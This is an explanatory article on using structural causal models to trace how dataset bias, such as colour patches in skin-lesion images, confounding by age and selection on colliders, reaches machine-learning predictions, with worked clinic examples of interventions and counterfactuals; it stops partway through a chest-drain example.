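# Using structural causal models to trace how dataset bias reaches machine-learning predictions

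## Dataset bias and why correlation cannot trace it

A structural causal model describes mathematically which variables in a system determine which others, and it can be drawn as a graph of arrows. Machine-learning researchers use these models to trace how bias in a dataset reaches the predictions of a system trained on it. Such bias is a pressing problem in medicine, where a diagnostic system may score well in testing for reasons unrelated to disease.

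Skin cancer diagnosis provides a well-documented case of dataset bias. The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) maintains the largest public archive of quality-controlled dermoscopic images, which are magnified photographs of the skin. In *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) retrieved 21,804 of these images, 2,506 showing malignant lesions and 19,298 showing benign ones. An elliptical coloured patch, which they describe as a colour calibration chart, lay beside the lesion in 8,973 (46%) of the benign images and in none of the malignant ones.

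The patches have no medical connection with the lesions. *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2025) reports that independent research groups contributed the archive's images, and that most of the patched ones come from a single study of moles in children, in which researchers placed large coloured patches next to healthy moles. The ISIC Archive lists a collection called "Moles in children" with 9,251 images, all diagnosed as benign through clinical assessment or a lack of change over time. These images therefore differ from the rest of the archive not only in the patches but also in the patients' age and often in how the diagnosis was made. A model fitted to the pooled images can learn the simple rule that a patch means the lesion is benign. This rule holds for every image Nauta and colleagues retrieved, but it would be dangerous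 in a clinic if a doctor placed a patch beside a melanoma.

### Learning from examples

Machine learning algorithms learn a task from examples instead of following explicitly programmed rules. In *Using Causal Inference to Globally Understand Black Box Predictors Beyond Saliency Maps*, Reimers, Runge and Denzler reduce any such method to two functions. The training function takes a training set, a collection of inputs paired with answers, and returns numbers called weights. The inference function takes those weights and a new input, and returns a prediction. A classifier is a model whose prediction is a class, or a score for each class.

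For the skin images, the input X is the photograph, the label Y is the recorded answer ("benign" or "malignant"), W stands for the weights, and Ŷ is the prediction, typically a probability of malignancy. The label can differ from D, the true state of the lesion, because the person or procedure that recorded it may have made a mistake. A feature is any property of the input, such as the lesion's average colour, its symmetry or the presence of a patch. A modern neural network learns which features to use during training instead of being given a list, so people have to find out afterwards which ones it uses. A bias variable, B, is one through which dataset bias may influence a prediction. Candidates include the patch and the patient's age.

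Two variables are dependent when knowing the value of one changes the probabilities for the other. Of the images that Nauta and colleagues retrieved, 11.5% are malignant. The share is 19.5% among images without a patch and zero among images with one, so patch and label are dependent. Correlation, in its usual form, measures the part of a dependence that a straight line can capture.

Two variables are conditionally dependent if they remain dependent when a third variable is held fixed. Suppose a pathologist diagnoses every lesion correctly from a tissue sample and never sees a photograph. Her diagnoses are statistically dependent on the patches, because every lesion photographed with a patch is benign. Among the benign lesions, however, her diagnosis is always "benign", whether or not the photograph contains a patch. Her diagnosis is also constant among the malignant lesions, none of which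 has a patch. Her diagnoses and the patches are therefore independent given the true condition.

### A fault in the data, not in the learning

Dataset bias is a dependence in the training data that a perfectly fitted model would learn, but that is either absent where people use the model or should not be relied on there. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, separate it from algorithmic bias, which concerns the errors that an imperfect model introduces. For example, a network may make such errors because it is too small or its training ended too early. Better engineering may fix these errors, but dataset bias would remain. Jones and Glocker ask what a model would learn if it made no errors on its biased training data, or on fresh data from the same source. On the ISIC images, such a model would give every patched lesion a zero probability of cancer,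 and it would be right each time. This idealisation is not far-fetched, since large networks often reach a training error close to zero.

They also give an exact criterion. Split the image into X_D, the structures that the disease causes, and X_A, the features that encode a sensitive attribute A such as sex or race. The data are unbiased if, for all values,

p(y | x_D) = p(y | x_D, x_A).

The equation means that once everything the disease did to the image is known, the sensitive features add no information about the label. The patch is not a sensitive attribute, but it can take the place of X_A in the equation, and the resulting equation does not hold in the archive. If two lesions look equally suspicious and only one has a patch beside it, only the lesion without the patch has any chance of a malignant label.

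Measuring accuracy on held-back test data, the usual safeguard in machine learning, does not catch dataset bias. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) explains that the test data tends to contain the same misleading cues as the training data, so accuracy stays high through model selection and evaluation. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) measured how much this can inflate test scores. They laid a translucent watermark over 80% of a set of dog photographs and 20% of a set of cat photographs, then trained networks to tell the animals apart. They scored the networks by the probability of ranking a random member of one class above a random member of the other, where 0.5 is guessing. The networks scored 0.92 on test images with the same watermark imbalance, but 0.79 on images where half the cats and half the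 dogs had the watermark. Networks trained and tested without watermarks scored 0.90, so the biased networks looked better when their test images shared the training bias.

*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) lists several names for this problem: shortcuts, spurious correlations, confounders and Clever Hans behaviour, named after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's posture. Some of these names describe what a model does, whereas dataset bias exists before anyone trains a model, and a given model may or may not learn it.

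"Bias" has other meanings. In statistics, it is the gap between an estimate's expected value and the true value. In psychology, it may mean a departure from rational choice or an unconscious preference. Traag and Waltman (2024), in *Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness*, propose to reserve the word for an unjustified direct causal effect. By their definition, the correlation between patches and benign labels in the archive is not a bias, because a patch on the skin does not affect the mole. But a classifier that lowers its cancer score because of the patch would be biased. The two usages are largely compatible, since theirs describes what a model may do with the kind of data fault that "dataset bias" refers to.

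### Correlation with the prediction

Suppose a hospital has bought a skin-lesion classifier and wants to know whether it uses the patches. Correlating the presence of a patch with the classifier's output cannot answer this question, because the two will correlate for any good classifier. Patches are associated with benign lesions, and a good classifier labels benign lesions benign, so its output correlates with the patches even if it ignores them, just as the pathologist's diagnoses do. Reimers, Runge and Denzler give a simpler example, in which one class consists of red circles and the other of green squares. A classifier that responds only to shape still has an output that correlates strongly with colour.

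They also ran a small experiment comparing four estimators of a hidden number that sets the spread of the values in a grid. One estimator, the counterpart of the pathologist, was an "oracle" that returned the right answer without reading the grid. Its output was still highly statistically dependent on the spread measured in the grid, a feature it could not have used.

A feature that a network uses may correlate with its output only slightly more strongly than features it ignores. Reimers, Runge and Denzler showed this in *Determining the Relevance of Features for Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a network on 10,000 images, each showing a box or a cross with a little random noise. Seven small pixel patterns occur in every box and in no cross, so any one of them is enough to tell the classes apart. They gave the network a single filter, just large enough to detect one pattern, so that they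 could read from the weights which pattern it used. The network classified every test image correctly. For each pattern, they then computed r², the share of the variation in the network's output that a linear function of the pattern explains. It was 1.000 for the pattern the network used and between 0.978 and 0.985 for the six it ignored.

The correct pattern ranks first, but only by a thin margin, and in an artificially simple problem where the classifier uses one feature and every candidate is listed. Nobody has such a list for the archive. If the classifier relied on an unlisted sign of childhood, such as the texture of young skin, the patch might well rank first without affecting the predictions. Correlation can also miss a feature that the classifier does use. Neural networks compute nonlinear functions, so one that raised its score for both very young and very old patients could show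 almost no linear correlation with age while relying on it heavily.

Correlation can also mislead auditors who look inside the network. They often use a linear probe, a simple model that tries to predict a chosen concept from the network's internal activations, and if it succeeds, they often conclude that the concept matters to the network. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) took a skin-cancer network trained only on images without a certain microscope-lens artefact. They audited it on a series of datasets into which they had pasted the artefact, raising its correlation with melanoma from 0.30 to 0.94 across the series. The probe's score for the artefact also rose, up to 12% of the total across 18 concepts and classes, although the network never changed. Their own method divides the variation in a layer among all the concepts and the outcome jointly, and it kept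 the artefact below 1% in the last two layers. It did better because it accounts for the outcome and the other concepts, which a plain correlation leaves out.

### Saliency maps

The other common tool is the saliency map, a heat map of the image regions that most influenced a classifier's output. Developers compute one by estimating how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly, by passing the output back through the network's layers, or by covering parts of the image and recording the effect. According to *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026), these maps routinely accompany mammography classifiers, and readers take a map that highlights the lesion as evidence that the classifier based its score on the cancer. In principle, saliency maps improve on correlation because they describe the function the network computes, not which features occur together in the data.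 They can also work in practice. In *Interpretations are useful*, Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019) published heat maps for an ordinary network trained on ISIC images, and the maps highlighted the coloured patches.

A patch, however, is an unusually convenient bias variable because it occupies a definite place in the picture. In *Conditional dependence tests reveal the usage of ABCD rule features*, Reimers, Penzel and colleagues examined twelve features of skin images, including the patient's age and sex and the asymmetry of the lesion, and could represent only the patch as a region. Asymmetry is a relation between two halves of a lesion, and age may show in body hair anywhere in the frame. If a map highlights the whole lesion, the network may be responding to its outline, its colours, its asymmetry or a property that dermatologists have not named. The same ambiguity arises with faces.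 The maps in *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA* (2026), an audit of a dataset of celebrity photographs, highlight the area around the nose and mouth but do not identify which property of appearance the classifier uses there. Each map also explains only one decision, so a general claim about the classifier requires many maps and someone's judgement of what they have in common.

Some of these limitations can be addressed. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) follows earlier work by the same researchers, which compared maps for Alzheimer's disease in brain scans with maps for sex and race. They inferred from the alignment between the maps that the disease classifiers used demographic cues invisible to humans. This comparison extends the tool to variables without a visible region, but it relies on inference from overlap, and two different features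 can occupy the same location.

A more serious doubt is whether the maps reflect what a network has learned. Clark and colleagues tested this with their watermarks. They trained some networks on images where the watermark was more common on one animal than the other, some on images where it was equally common on cats and dogs, and some on images without it, then applied five saliency methods to all of them. When a test image contained the watermark, the watermarked area received about twice the average importance, however the network had been trained. The presence of the watermark in the test image accounted for 45% to 67% of the variation in that area's importance score, while whether the watermark had been informative or uninformative during training accounted for 2% to 3%. A plain edge-detection filter, which does not use the network, produced similar pictures.

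The highlight has some basis in these cases. Networks trained without watermarks performed somewhat worse on images that contained one, so the watermark evidently affected their predictions. But an auditor looking for dataset bias needs to distinguish this effect from a learned association between watermark and class. The experiments used particular networks and the methods' default settings, and other combinations may do better.

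Earlier work had found that detecting a spurious cue depends heavily on what the auditor knows beforehand. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained networks to rely on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a network as reliant only if adding the cue pushed more than 85% of eligible images into the associated class. Saliency methods could confirm reliance on the tag and the stripes when the researchers knew what to look for. The methods did poorly on the blur and raised false alarms about networks that did not rely on the cue. In a companion study with 200 participants, people who had no warning of the cue could not detect the reliance with any of the explanation methods tested.

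Even if the hospital knew for certain that its classifier used the patches, as Reimers, Penzel and colleagues found by other means for 22 of 23 classifiers, it would still need to know which bias variables influence the prediction, and by what route. The children's study brought patches and young patients into the archive together, so a classifier might respond to the patch itself, to signs of youth in the skin, or to both. Painting over the patches would deal with only the first.

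## How a structural causal model describes variables and their direct and indirect causes

To tell one route from another, an auditor needs a description of how each variable comes by its value. A structural causal model (SCM) is such a description. It has four parts, in the definition of Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*:

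- endogenous variables, whose values the model computes;
- exogenous variables, whose values come from outside the model;
- one equation for each endogenous variable, which computes it from exogenous variables and other endogenous ones;
- a probability distribution over the exogenous variables.

The equals sign in these equations works like assignment in a computer program, so the right-hand side determines the left and not the reverse. Most applications use acyclic models, in which no variable influences itself through other variables. In an acyclic model, the values of the exogenous variables determine the values of all the others, so all of the model's randomness comes from the distribution over the exogenous variables.

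### A model of a skin clinic

In a hypothetical clinic, doctors sometimes draw a pen mark on the skin beside a lesion before photographing it. The variable A is 1 for an older patient and 0 for a younger one, Y is 1 for a melanoma and 0 for a benign lesion, and B is 1 if the photograph shows a mark and 0 if it doesn't. For simplicity, we assume that every recorded label is correct, so Y stands for both the disease and its label.

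Half of the patients are older. A lesion is a melanoma with probability 0.1 in a younger patient and 0.3 in an older one. Doctors mark a benign lesion with probability 0.1 and a melanoma with probability 0.7. These invented numbers give three equations:

A = 1 if U_A < 0.5, otherwise 0

Y = 1 if U_Y < 0.1 + 0.2A, otherwise 0

B = 1 if U_B < 0.1 + 0.6Y, otherwise 0

The exogenous variables U_A, U_Y and U_B are independent random numbers, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For an older patient, the threshold in the second equation is 0.3, so U_Y falls below it 30% of the time. U_Y stands for everything apart from age that decides whether the lesion is a melanoma, such as sun exposure, inherited risk and luck. U_B stands for everything apart from the disease that decides whether the doctor uses the pen. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, write a model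 of university admissions in the same style.

To draw the model, put down one node for each endogenous variable and add an arrow from each variable to every variable whose equation contains it. The result is

A → Y → B

The graph usually omits the exogenous variables. It also omits the numbers, so the same graph would fit a clinic where melanoma became rarer with age, or where doctors marked mainly benign lesions. Plečko and Bareinboim point out that an arrow only allows for a direct influence, whereas a missing arrow rules one out, so the assumptions lie in the missing arrows. In this graph, the missing arrow from A to B represents the assumption that a patient's age affects whether doctors draw a mark only through its effect on the disease.

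### Where the model stops

The modeler chooses which variables are exogenous. According to the textbook *Causal Inference in Statistics*, these are variables for which "we choose, for whatever reason, not to explain how they are caused". Its example is a model of asthma treatment and lung function that takes the level of air pollution as given. A model of traffic policy would instead include an equation for air pollution.

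The skin clinic's model could include fewer or more causes. Someone who did not care about age could drop A and write "Y = 1 if U_Y < 0.2", where U_Y now includes age among the many unnamed influences on the disease. Someone modelling the ISIC archive would want to add a variable for the study that contributed each image, because one study recruited children and so determined its patients' ages.

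A modeller may also leave a variable out because it hardly varies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) describes a gas grill whose flame depends on the gas level and the igniter. The flame also needs oxygen, but none of the equations include it, so they hold only while there is enough oxygen. Similarly, the third equation of the skin model holds only while the clinic's doctors keep their present habits.

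The independence of the exogenous variables is a stronger assumption, which rules out any unmeasured common cause of two variables in the model. For example, some patients may attend a specialist centre that receives more melanomas than other clinics and whose doctors also mark more lesions of every kind. If the centre is not in the model, its influence enters through both U_Y and U_B, which makes them dependent. Modellers show this dependence with a double-headed arrow between Y and B. If they have recorded where each patient was treated, they can instead add the centre as a confounder C, with arrows to both Y and B.

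Shared exogenous variables can make two variables dependent without a causal effect between them. In an example from Bareinboim and colleagues, someone rolls two dice, which are the exogenous variables, and announces only their sum and difference. Neither number influences the other, but a listener who hears that the sum is two knows that the difference is zero.

The definition of an SCM does not itself require exogenous variables to be independent. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) note in *Causal Inference* that some authors call any such system of equations an SCM, while others reserve the name for systems whose exogenous variables are independent.

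### Direct and indirect causes

*Causal Inference in Statistics* defines causes using the model's equations. A variable is a direct cause of another if it appears in the other's equation, and it is a cause if it is a direct cause of the other or of any of the other's causes. In the clinic, A is a direct cause of Y, and Y is a direct cause of B. A is only an indirect cause of B because it does not appear in B's equation.

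An indirect cause can have a considerable effect. Of every 100 younger patients, 10 have a melanoma and 90 have a benign lesion. Doctors mark 7 of the melanomas and 9 of the benign lesions, so the probability of a mark is 0.16. Of every 100 older patients, 30 have a melanoma and 70 have a benign lesion. Doctors mark 21 of the melanomas and 7 of the benign lesions, so the probability is 0.28. Doctors in the model don't consider age when they mark lesions, so age raises the probability of a mark only by making melanoma more likely.

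One can check for a direct cause by changing the candidate while holding all the other variables fixed. At any age, the probability of a mark is 0.1 if the lesion stays benign and 0.7 if it stays malignant. Age therefore affects the marks only through the disease (Y), which makes Y a mediator.

A variable at the start of a chain of arrows does not always affect the variable at the end. Suppose Y had three values, for benign lesions, thin melanomas and thick melanomas. If ageing only turned thin melanomas into thick ones, and doctors marked both equally often, then age would affect the disease and the disease would affect the marks, but age would not affect the marks. The textbook treats such cases as rare, and allows for them by calling a variable further up a chain a "potential cause".

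Whether a cause is direct also depends on which variables the model includes. A melanoma does not move the doctor's hand. The doctor looks at the lesion, becomes suspicious and then draws the mark. Let S be 1 if the doctor finds the lesion suspicious, and suppose that this happens with probability 0.125 for a benign lesion and 0.875 for a melanoma. Suppose also that doctors mark 80% of suspicious lesions and no others. The probability of a mark is then 0.125 × 0.8 = 0.1 for a benign lesion and 0.875 × 0.8 = 0.7 for a melanoma, exactly as before. But the graph is now

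A → Y → S → B

and the disease has become an indirect cause of the mark. Removing a variable has the opposite effect. A modeller with no diagnoses would leave out Y and write "B = 1 if U_B < 0.16 + 0.12A", with the arrow A → B. Age is now a direct cause of the marks.

The three models describe the same clinic and give the same value for every probability they share. "Direct" therefore means "not through any other variable in this model". An auditor who reports that age directly affects a prediction has shown only that this effect does not pass through the mediators in the model. Adding more mediators might make the direct effect indirect.

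### Seeing and doing

Suppose that an auditor pulls out all the photographs with a mark and counts the melanomas. One lesion in five at the clinic is a melanoma, and doctors mark 70% of these, so marked melanomas make up 14% of all lesions. Marked benign lesions make up another 8%, which is 10% of the remaining 80%. The probability of melanoma among marked lesions is therefore

P(Y=1 | B=1) = 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.08) = 0.636

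Now suppose that the clinic orders its doctors to mark every lesion. They will still find melanomas in one lesion out of five, because ink does not cause cancer. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who did much to develop these models, writes such an action as do(B=1). To compute its effect, one replaces the equation for B with "B = 1", leaves the other equations as they are, and solves the system again. The equations for A and Y do not contain B, so

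P(Y=1 | do(B=1)) = 0.2

The intervention deletes the arrow from Y to B in the graph. The mark no longer depends on the disease, so it carries no information about whether a patient has melanoma. A classifier that learned from the old photographs to treat a mark as a sign of melanoma would overestimate most patients' risk under the new rule.

Intervening on a variable sometimes has the same result as observing it. If a benign lesion could be turned into a melanoma, doctors would mark it with probability 0.7, the same as the proportion they mark among the melanomas they already see. Observing B is informative about Y because Y influences B, but changing B does not change Y.

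When two variables share a cause, the association between them can differ from the effect of one on the other, even if one does cause the other. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a hypothetical drug that appears to save lives but lowers overall survival. Some patients in their model have a natural resistance to a disease. Of these, 95% also have high blood pressure, which nobody else has. Physicians give the drug to 90% of patients with high blood pressure and to 10% of the rest, so most people who take it are resistant and would probably have survived anyway. Among patients who took the drug, 74% survive, compared with 32% of those who did not. But if everyone took it, only 25% would survive, and if nobody did, 40% would. The drug helps resistant patients but harms the others, and there are three times as many of them.

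Replacing one equation and keeping the rest assumes that the other mechanisms do not change in response. Wang and colleagues call this assumption autonomy and warn that it can fail, for example when a treatment changes how patients behave or how someone measures the outcome. Marking every lesion in the clinic does not change the disease, but it might change the diagnoses recorded as labels if the people recording them are used to reading a mark as a colleague's warning. A model with separate variables for the disease and the label would then need a new equation for the label.

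### What would have happened otherwise

An intervention concerns what happens to a population, or to the next patient, after someone acts, while a counterfactual concerns a particular case whose outcome is already known. Wang and colleagues illustrate the difference with an example from an earlier textbook. Someone offers you $10,000 for predicting a coin flip, and you guess heads and lose. Guessing heads rather than tails doesn't change your expected winnings, since either guess wins half the time. But given that you guessed heads and lost, guessing tails would have made you $10,000 richer.

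We can use an SCM to answer counterfactual questions because the exogenous values describe the individual case. For example, if an older woman at the clinic has a melanoma with a mark beside it, then A, Y and B are all 1. We can ask whether the mark would be there if she had been younger, and calculate the answer in three steps.

1. *Infer the exogenous values.* She is older and has a melanoma, so her U_Y must lie below 0.3. The doctor marked the melanoma, so U_B must lie below 0.7. Within these limits, every value remains equally likely.

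2. *Change the equation.* Replace the equation for A with "A = 0" and leave the other two as they are.

3. *Recompute.* A younger patient has a melanoma only if U_Y is below 0.1, which is true of a third of the values below 0.3. In that case the mark stays, because U_B is already known to be below 0.7. In the other two thirds of cases the lesion is benign, and the doctor marks it only if U_B is below 0.1, which has a probability of 1/7. The total is 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/7 = 3/7, or about 0.429.

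Under the corresponding intervention, in which the clinic sees only younger patients, the probability of a mark is much lower, at 0.16. The woman's probability is higher because her melanoma and her mark are evidence about her exogenous values, which the change in age does not affect.

In the drug example, Bareinboim and colleagues use the same kind of reasoning to judge the physicians' decisions. Only about 2% of the untreated patients who died would have survived with the drug, while about 89% of the untreated patients who survived would have died with it. The drug would do great harm as a general policy, but the physicians were mostly right about which patients to leave untreated.

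### Reading independences from the graph

The graph also implies which variables should be independent in the data, and an auditor can check these independences without knowing any of the equations. Whether two variables should be independent depends on how arrows meet along the paths between them. A path is any route along the arrows, regardless of which way they point.

In a chain, such as A → Y → B, the two ends are usually dependent, and holding the middle variable fixed makes them independent. Older patients at the clinic have more marks than younger ones, but 70% of melanomas in each age group have a mark.

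In a fork, one variable influences two others. The children's study in the ISIC archive supplied both patches and young patients, so the graph contains age ← study → patch. This makes age and patches dependent across the archive, but within a single study they would be independent unless something else connected them.

A collider, which is a variable that two others influence, behaves in the opposite way. Its two causes may be independent at first and become dependent when someone holds the collider fixed. Suppose doctors choose a tenth of all lesions at random for a teaching collection, T, and mark every one of them. Among the other lesions, they mark two thirds of the melanomas and none of the benign ones. Benign lesions then have a mark with probability 0.1 and melanomas with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.7, so the clinic's figures are unchanged. The relevant part of the graph is Y →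 B ← T.

Since the doctors choose at random, a lesion in the teaching collection is a melanoma with probability 0.2, like any other lesion. Among marked lesions, those in the collection are still melanomas with probability 0.2, but all those outside it are melanomas, because the doctors had no other reason to mark them. Selecting only marked lesions therefore makes membership in the collection highly informative about the disease, although the two are unrelated among lesions as a whole.

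A rule named d-separation, where the d stands for "directional", combines these patterns. Choose two variables and a set of other variables to hold fixed. The set blocks a path if either of the following is true:

- the path contains a chain or a fork whose middle variable is in the set;
- the path contains a collider, and neither the collider nor anything it influences is in the set.

If the set blocks every path between the two variables, it d-separates them. When the exogenous variables are independent, d-separated variables must be independent given the set, whatever the equations are. An equivalent condition is that one can multiply together the probability of each variable given its direct causes to obtain the probability of any combination of values. For the clinic this gives

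P(A, Y, B) = P(A) × P(Y | A) × P(B | Y)

so the probability that a lesion belongs to an older patient, is a melanoma and has a mark is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.105. The right-hand side needs only five numbers: one for age, two for the disease and two for the marks. An unrestricted table of three yes-or-no variables needs seven. The missing arrow from A to B accounts for the difference, since it requires that age make no difference to the marks among melanomas and none among benign lesions.

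An auditor can test both requirements against the clinic's records. If doctors marked 80% of melanomas in older patients and 60% in younger ones, and the sample was too large for this difference to be chance, the graph would be wrong. Either age influences the marks by some other route, or the variables have an unmeasured common cause. If the proportions matched, the graph would pass the test, although other graphs might pass it too. A graph with an arrow between every pair of variables implies no independences, so it cannot fail such a test.

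Inferring a missing arrow from an independence in the data requires the further assumption that causal influences do not cancel out. Suppose that the clinic's doctors marked only 30% of melanomas in older patients, perhaps because they thought the diagnosis obvious, and that everything else stayed the same. The probability of a mark in an older patient would be 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.16, the same as for younger patients. Age and marks would be independent overall because age's direct influence on the marks would cancel out its influence through the disease.

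Researchers usually rule out such coincidences by assuming faithfulness, which means that the data contain no independences beyond those that d-separation implies. Exact cancellation requires perfectly matched numbers, and Wang and colleagues cite a proof that it has probability zero if one picks the numbers for a given graph at random. They add that near-cancellations may be common, and researchers may be unable to tell a very weak dependence from none in a sample of ordinary size.

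### The three levels

Pearl arranges causal questions on three levels, which he and the journalist Dana Mackenzie named the "ladder of causation". Association concerns what one can learn by observing, intervention concerns what would follow from an action, and counterfactuals concern what would have happened in a known case if something had been different. One can use the clinic's equations to answer questions on all three levels.

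| Level | Activity | Question about the clinic | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Seeing | How likely is a melanoma if the lesion has a mark? | 0.636 |
| Intervention | Doing | How likely is a melanoma if doctors mark every lesion? | 0.2 |
| Counterfactual | Imagining | Would this older woman's lesion, a marked melanoma, have had a mark if she had been younger? | 0.429 |

Researchers have data but rarely know the equations. Shpitser and Pearl (2008) write in *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy* that each level of the hierarchy requires more detailed information than the one below it.

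Observational data cannot settle the second question in the table, because another model produces the same data and gives a different answer. This model reverses both arrows, so that B → Y → A. A mark appears with probability 0.22 and affects the probability of melanoma, which is 0.636 with a mark and 0.077 without one. The patient is then older with probability 0.75 if the lesion is a melanoma and 0.4375 if it is benign. Every combination of age, disease and mark is exactly as common as in the original model, so no quantity of patient records could distinguish the two. In the reversed model, however, marking every lesion would raise the rate of melanoma to 63.6%. People would reject this model because they know from outside the records that ink does not cause melanoma.

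Bareinboim and colleagues prove that this difficulty is general. For any SCM, another one matches it on every association but differs on some intervention. Experiments likewise almost never settle all counterfactuals. An SCM drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. One exception would be if doctors marked every melanoma and no benign lesion, because experiments would establish this and therefore show what the doctors would have done in any particular case. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) reaches a similar conclusion by another route, showing that substantive causal inference without assumptions is possible only for a "meager" set of SCMs, one that is negligibly small in a topological sense.

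These theorems concern data alone. Causal inference consists largely of adding assumptions to the data, often as a graph, and working out which questions can then be answered. Bareinboim (2025) describes this procedure as an engine that takes a question, a model and some data, and returns whether the answer can be computed from the model and data. If it can, the answer is identifiable.

The drug example shows how much a graph can contribute. Resistance influences blood pressure, which influences the physicians' choice, and resistance also influences survival. The only path between drug and survival that does not start with an arrow out of the drug is therefore

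drug ← blood pressure ← resistance → survival

and holding blood pressure fixed blocks it. A researcher who trusted this graph could compare patients with the same blood pressure, then average over the whole population:

P(survival | do(drug)) = Σ P(survival | drug, blood pressure) × P(blood pressure)

where the sum runs over high and normal blood pressure. In the model, 23.75% of patients have high blood pressure, and all of those who take the drug survive. Of the remaining patients who take it, 1.64% survive. The sum is 0.2375 × 1 + 0.7625 × 0.0164 = 0.25, the true effect of giving everyone the drug. The researcher has found it without running an experiment or measuring resistance, but a different graph could have called for a different formula.

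Even a correct graph and unlimited experiments are not enough to answer the third question in the table. Suppose that younger patients have a melanoma when U_Y is above 0.9 instead of below 0.1, while the clinic's arrows and probabilities stay the same. Younger patients still have a melanoma 10% of the time, so no record or experiment would reveal the change. But the older woman's U_Y is below 0.3, so she would certainly not have had a melanoma if she had been younger, and the probability that her lesion would have had a mark falls from 3/7 to 1/7. A similar change to the equation for B reduces that probability to zero.

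The original equations give the highest possible figure because they rest on the unstated assumptions that anyone who would have a melanoma when younger would also have one when older, and that a doctor who would mark a lesion if it were benign would also mark it if it were malignant. Wang and colleagues call such assumptions monotonicity and note that a causal graph cannot express them.

The independence of the exogenous variables is a much stronger assumption than it looks once we consider counterfactuals. One can think of U_Y as a list of two facts about a patient: whether she would have a melanoma if younger and whether she would have one if older. U_B is a similar list for the mark. Independence is a claim about these complete lists, and no experiment can reveal a complete list because each patient is either older or younger.

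Wang and colleagues count the numbers needed to describe how three yes-or-no variables would respond to one another. The variables are a background characteristic, a treatment and an outcome, and each may depend on all the earlier ones. Without any assumptions, the description takes 127 numbers. Assuming that the treatment and the outcome have no unmeasured common cause reduces this to 123 and is enough to compute the treatment's average effect. Assuming that the exogenous variables are independent reduces it to 19, but most of the 104 additional restrictions cannot be tested even in a randomised trial.

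## How bias enters a dataset

A cue in an image carries information about the label whenever an open path connects the two in the causal graph, even if the cue has no medical meaning. *DISCO* (Kavak, Wolf and Wachinger, 2026) traces dataset bias to three kinds of path. The cue and the condition may share a cause, they may both influence which cases enter the dataset, or the condition may produce the cue through an intermediate step that a model should not rely on.

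### Confounders

Old age makes Alzheimer's disease more likely, and it also changes the brains of people who never develop the disease. With C for age, D for the disease and X for a brain scan, the graph contains

D ← C → X

A model can therefore predict the disease fairly well by estimating age from the scan. Kavak and colleagues warn that the model may rely mostly on signs of age instead of markers of the disease. It would then wrongly diagnose healthy old people and miss the disease in younger patients.

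Zhao, Adeli and Pohl (2020), in *Training confounder-free deep learning models for medical applications*, observed errors of this kind when they trained an ordinary neural network to distinguish brain scans of 122 people with HIV from those of 223 healthy controls. The patients' average age was 51, and the controls' was 45. Among patients and controls of matching ages, the network recognised 65.7% of the older patients but only 36.3% of the younger ones. A version trained to ignore age recognised 76.4% and 62.7% respectively, a gap about half as large. The remaining gap may arise because HIV is harder to see in younger brains.

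Age may not have influenced infection, although Zhao and colleagues call it a confounder. The age gap between the groups could instead reflect who took part in the study. The network would learn the same thing in either case.

*On the Use of Causal Models to Build Better Datasets* (Garcea, Morra and Lamberti, 2021) describes a system that detects wet roads from surveillance cameras. The camera's location is a confounder because it affects both how often the road is wet and how the picture looks. A model could therefore learn to recognise rainy places instead of water on the road.

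### Colliders opened by selection

Selecting cases by a collider can make its causes dependent, as with the marked lesions in the skin clinic. Suppose that two unrelated conditions, D and B, each affect 10% of people, and that a hospital admits everyone who has at least one of them and nobody else. Developers use the hospital's scans to train a model that recognises D. If S is 1 for people who enter the dataset, the graph is

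D → S ← B

Of every 1,000 people, 10 have both conditions, 90 have only D, 90 have only B, and 810 have neither. The hospital admits the 190 who have at least one condition. Among the 100 patients with B, 10 have D, so the probability of D is 0.1, as it is in the population. Among the 90 patients without B, the probability is 1, because they would not have been admitted without D.

A model trained on these patients would learn that a scan without signs of B means D. This rule is always right in the hospital, but a screening programme that applied it to all 1,000 people would diagnose D in the 900 who don't have B, and 810 of those diagnoses would be wrong.

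*Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity* (Griffith, Morris and colleagues, 2020) gives a simplified example from the early pandemic in Britain, in which only health workers and people ill enough to need hospital care could get a test. The health workers who tested positive would include many mild cases, while everyone else who tested positive would be severely ill. Working in healthcare would then appear to protect people from severe disease, even if exposure to the virus at work made their illness worse.

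Griffith and colleagues also discuss a study that used data from a symptom-tracking app. People who took ACE inhibitors, a type of blood pressure drug, were twice as likely as others to report an infection, but among users who had been tested for infection, the drug appeared mildly protective. Griffith and colleagues consider differences in selection the simplest explanation for the reversal, and the study's researchers found that non-random participation could account for the original association.

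The direction of the bias depends on how the two causes combine to affect admission. If the hospital admitted 10% of people with neither condition, 30% of people with exactly one and 90% of people with both, each condition would triple the chance of admission regardless of the other, and D and B would remain independent among the patients. With the other rates unchanged, D and B would be negatively associated if the hospital admitted fewer than 90% of people with both conditions, and positively associated if it admitted more.

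Selection bias matters when a model is applied to people whom the original selection would have left out. Griffith and colleagues point out that a model of test results developed in London should still work in the north-east of England if the same factors decide who gets a test in both places.

### Unwanted mediators

A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a tube, called a chest drain, to let air out of the chest. The drain is visible on later X-rays. With D for the collapsed lung and B for the drain, the graph contains

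D → B → X

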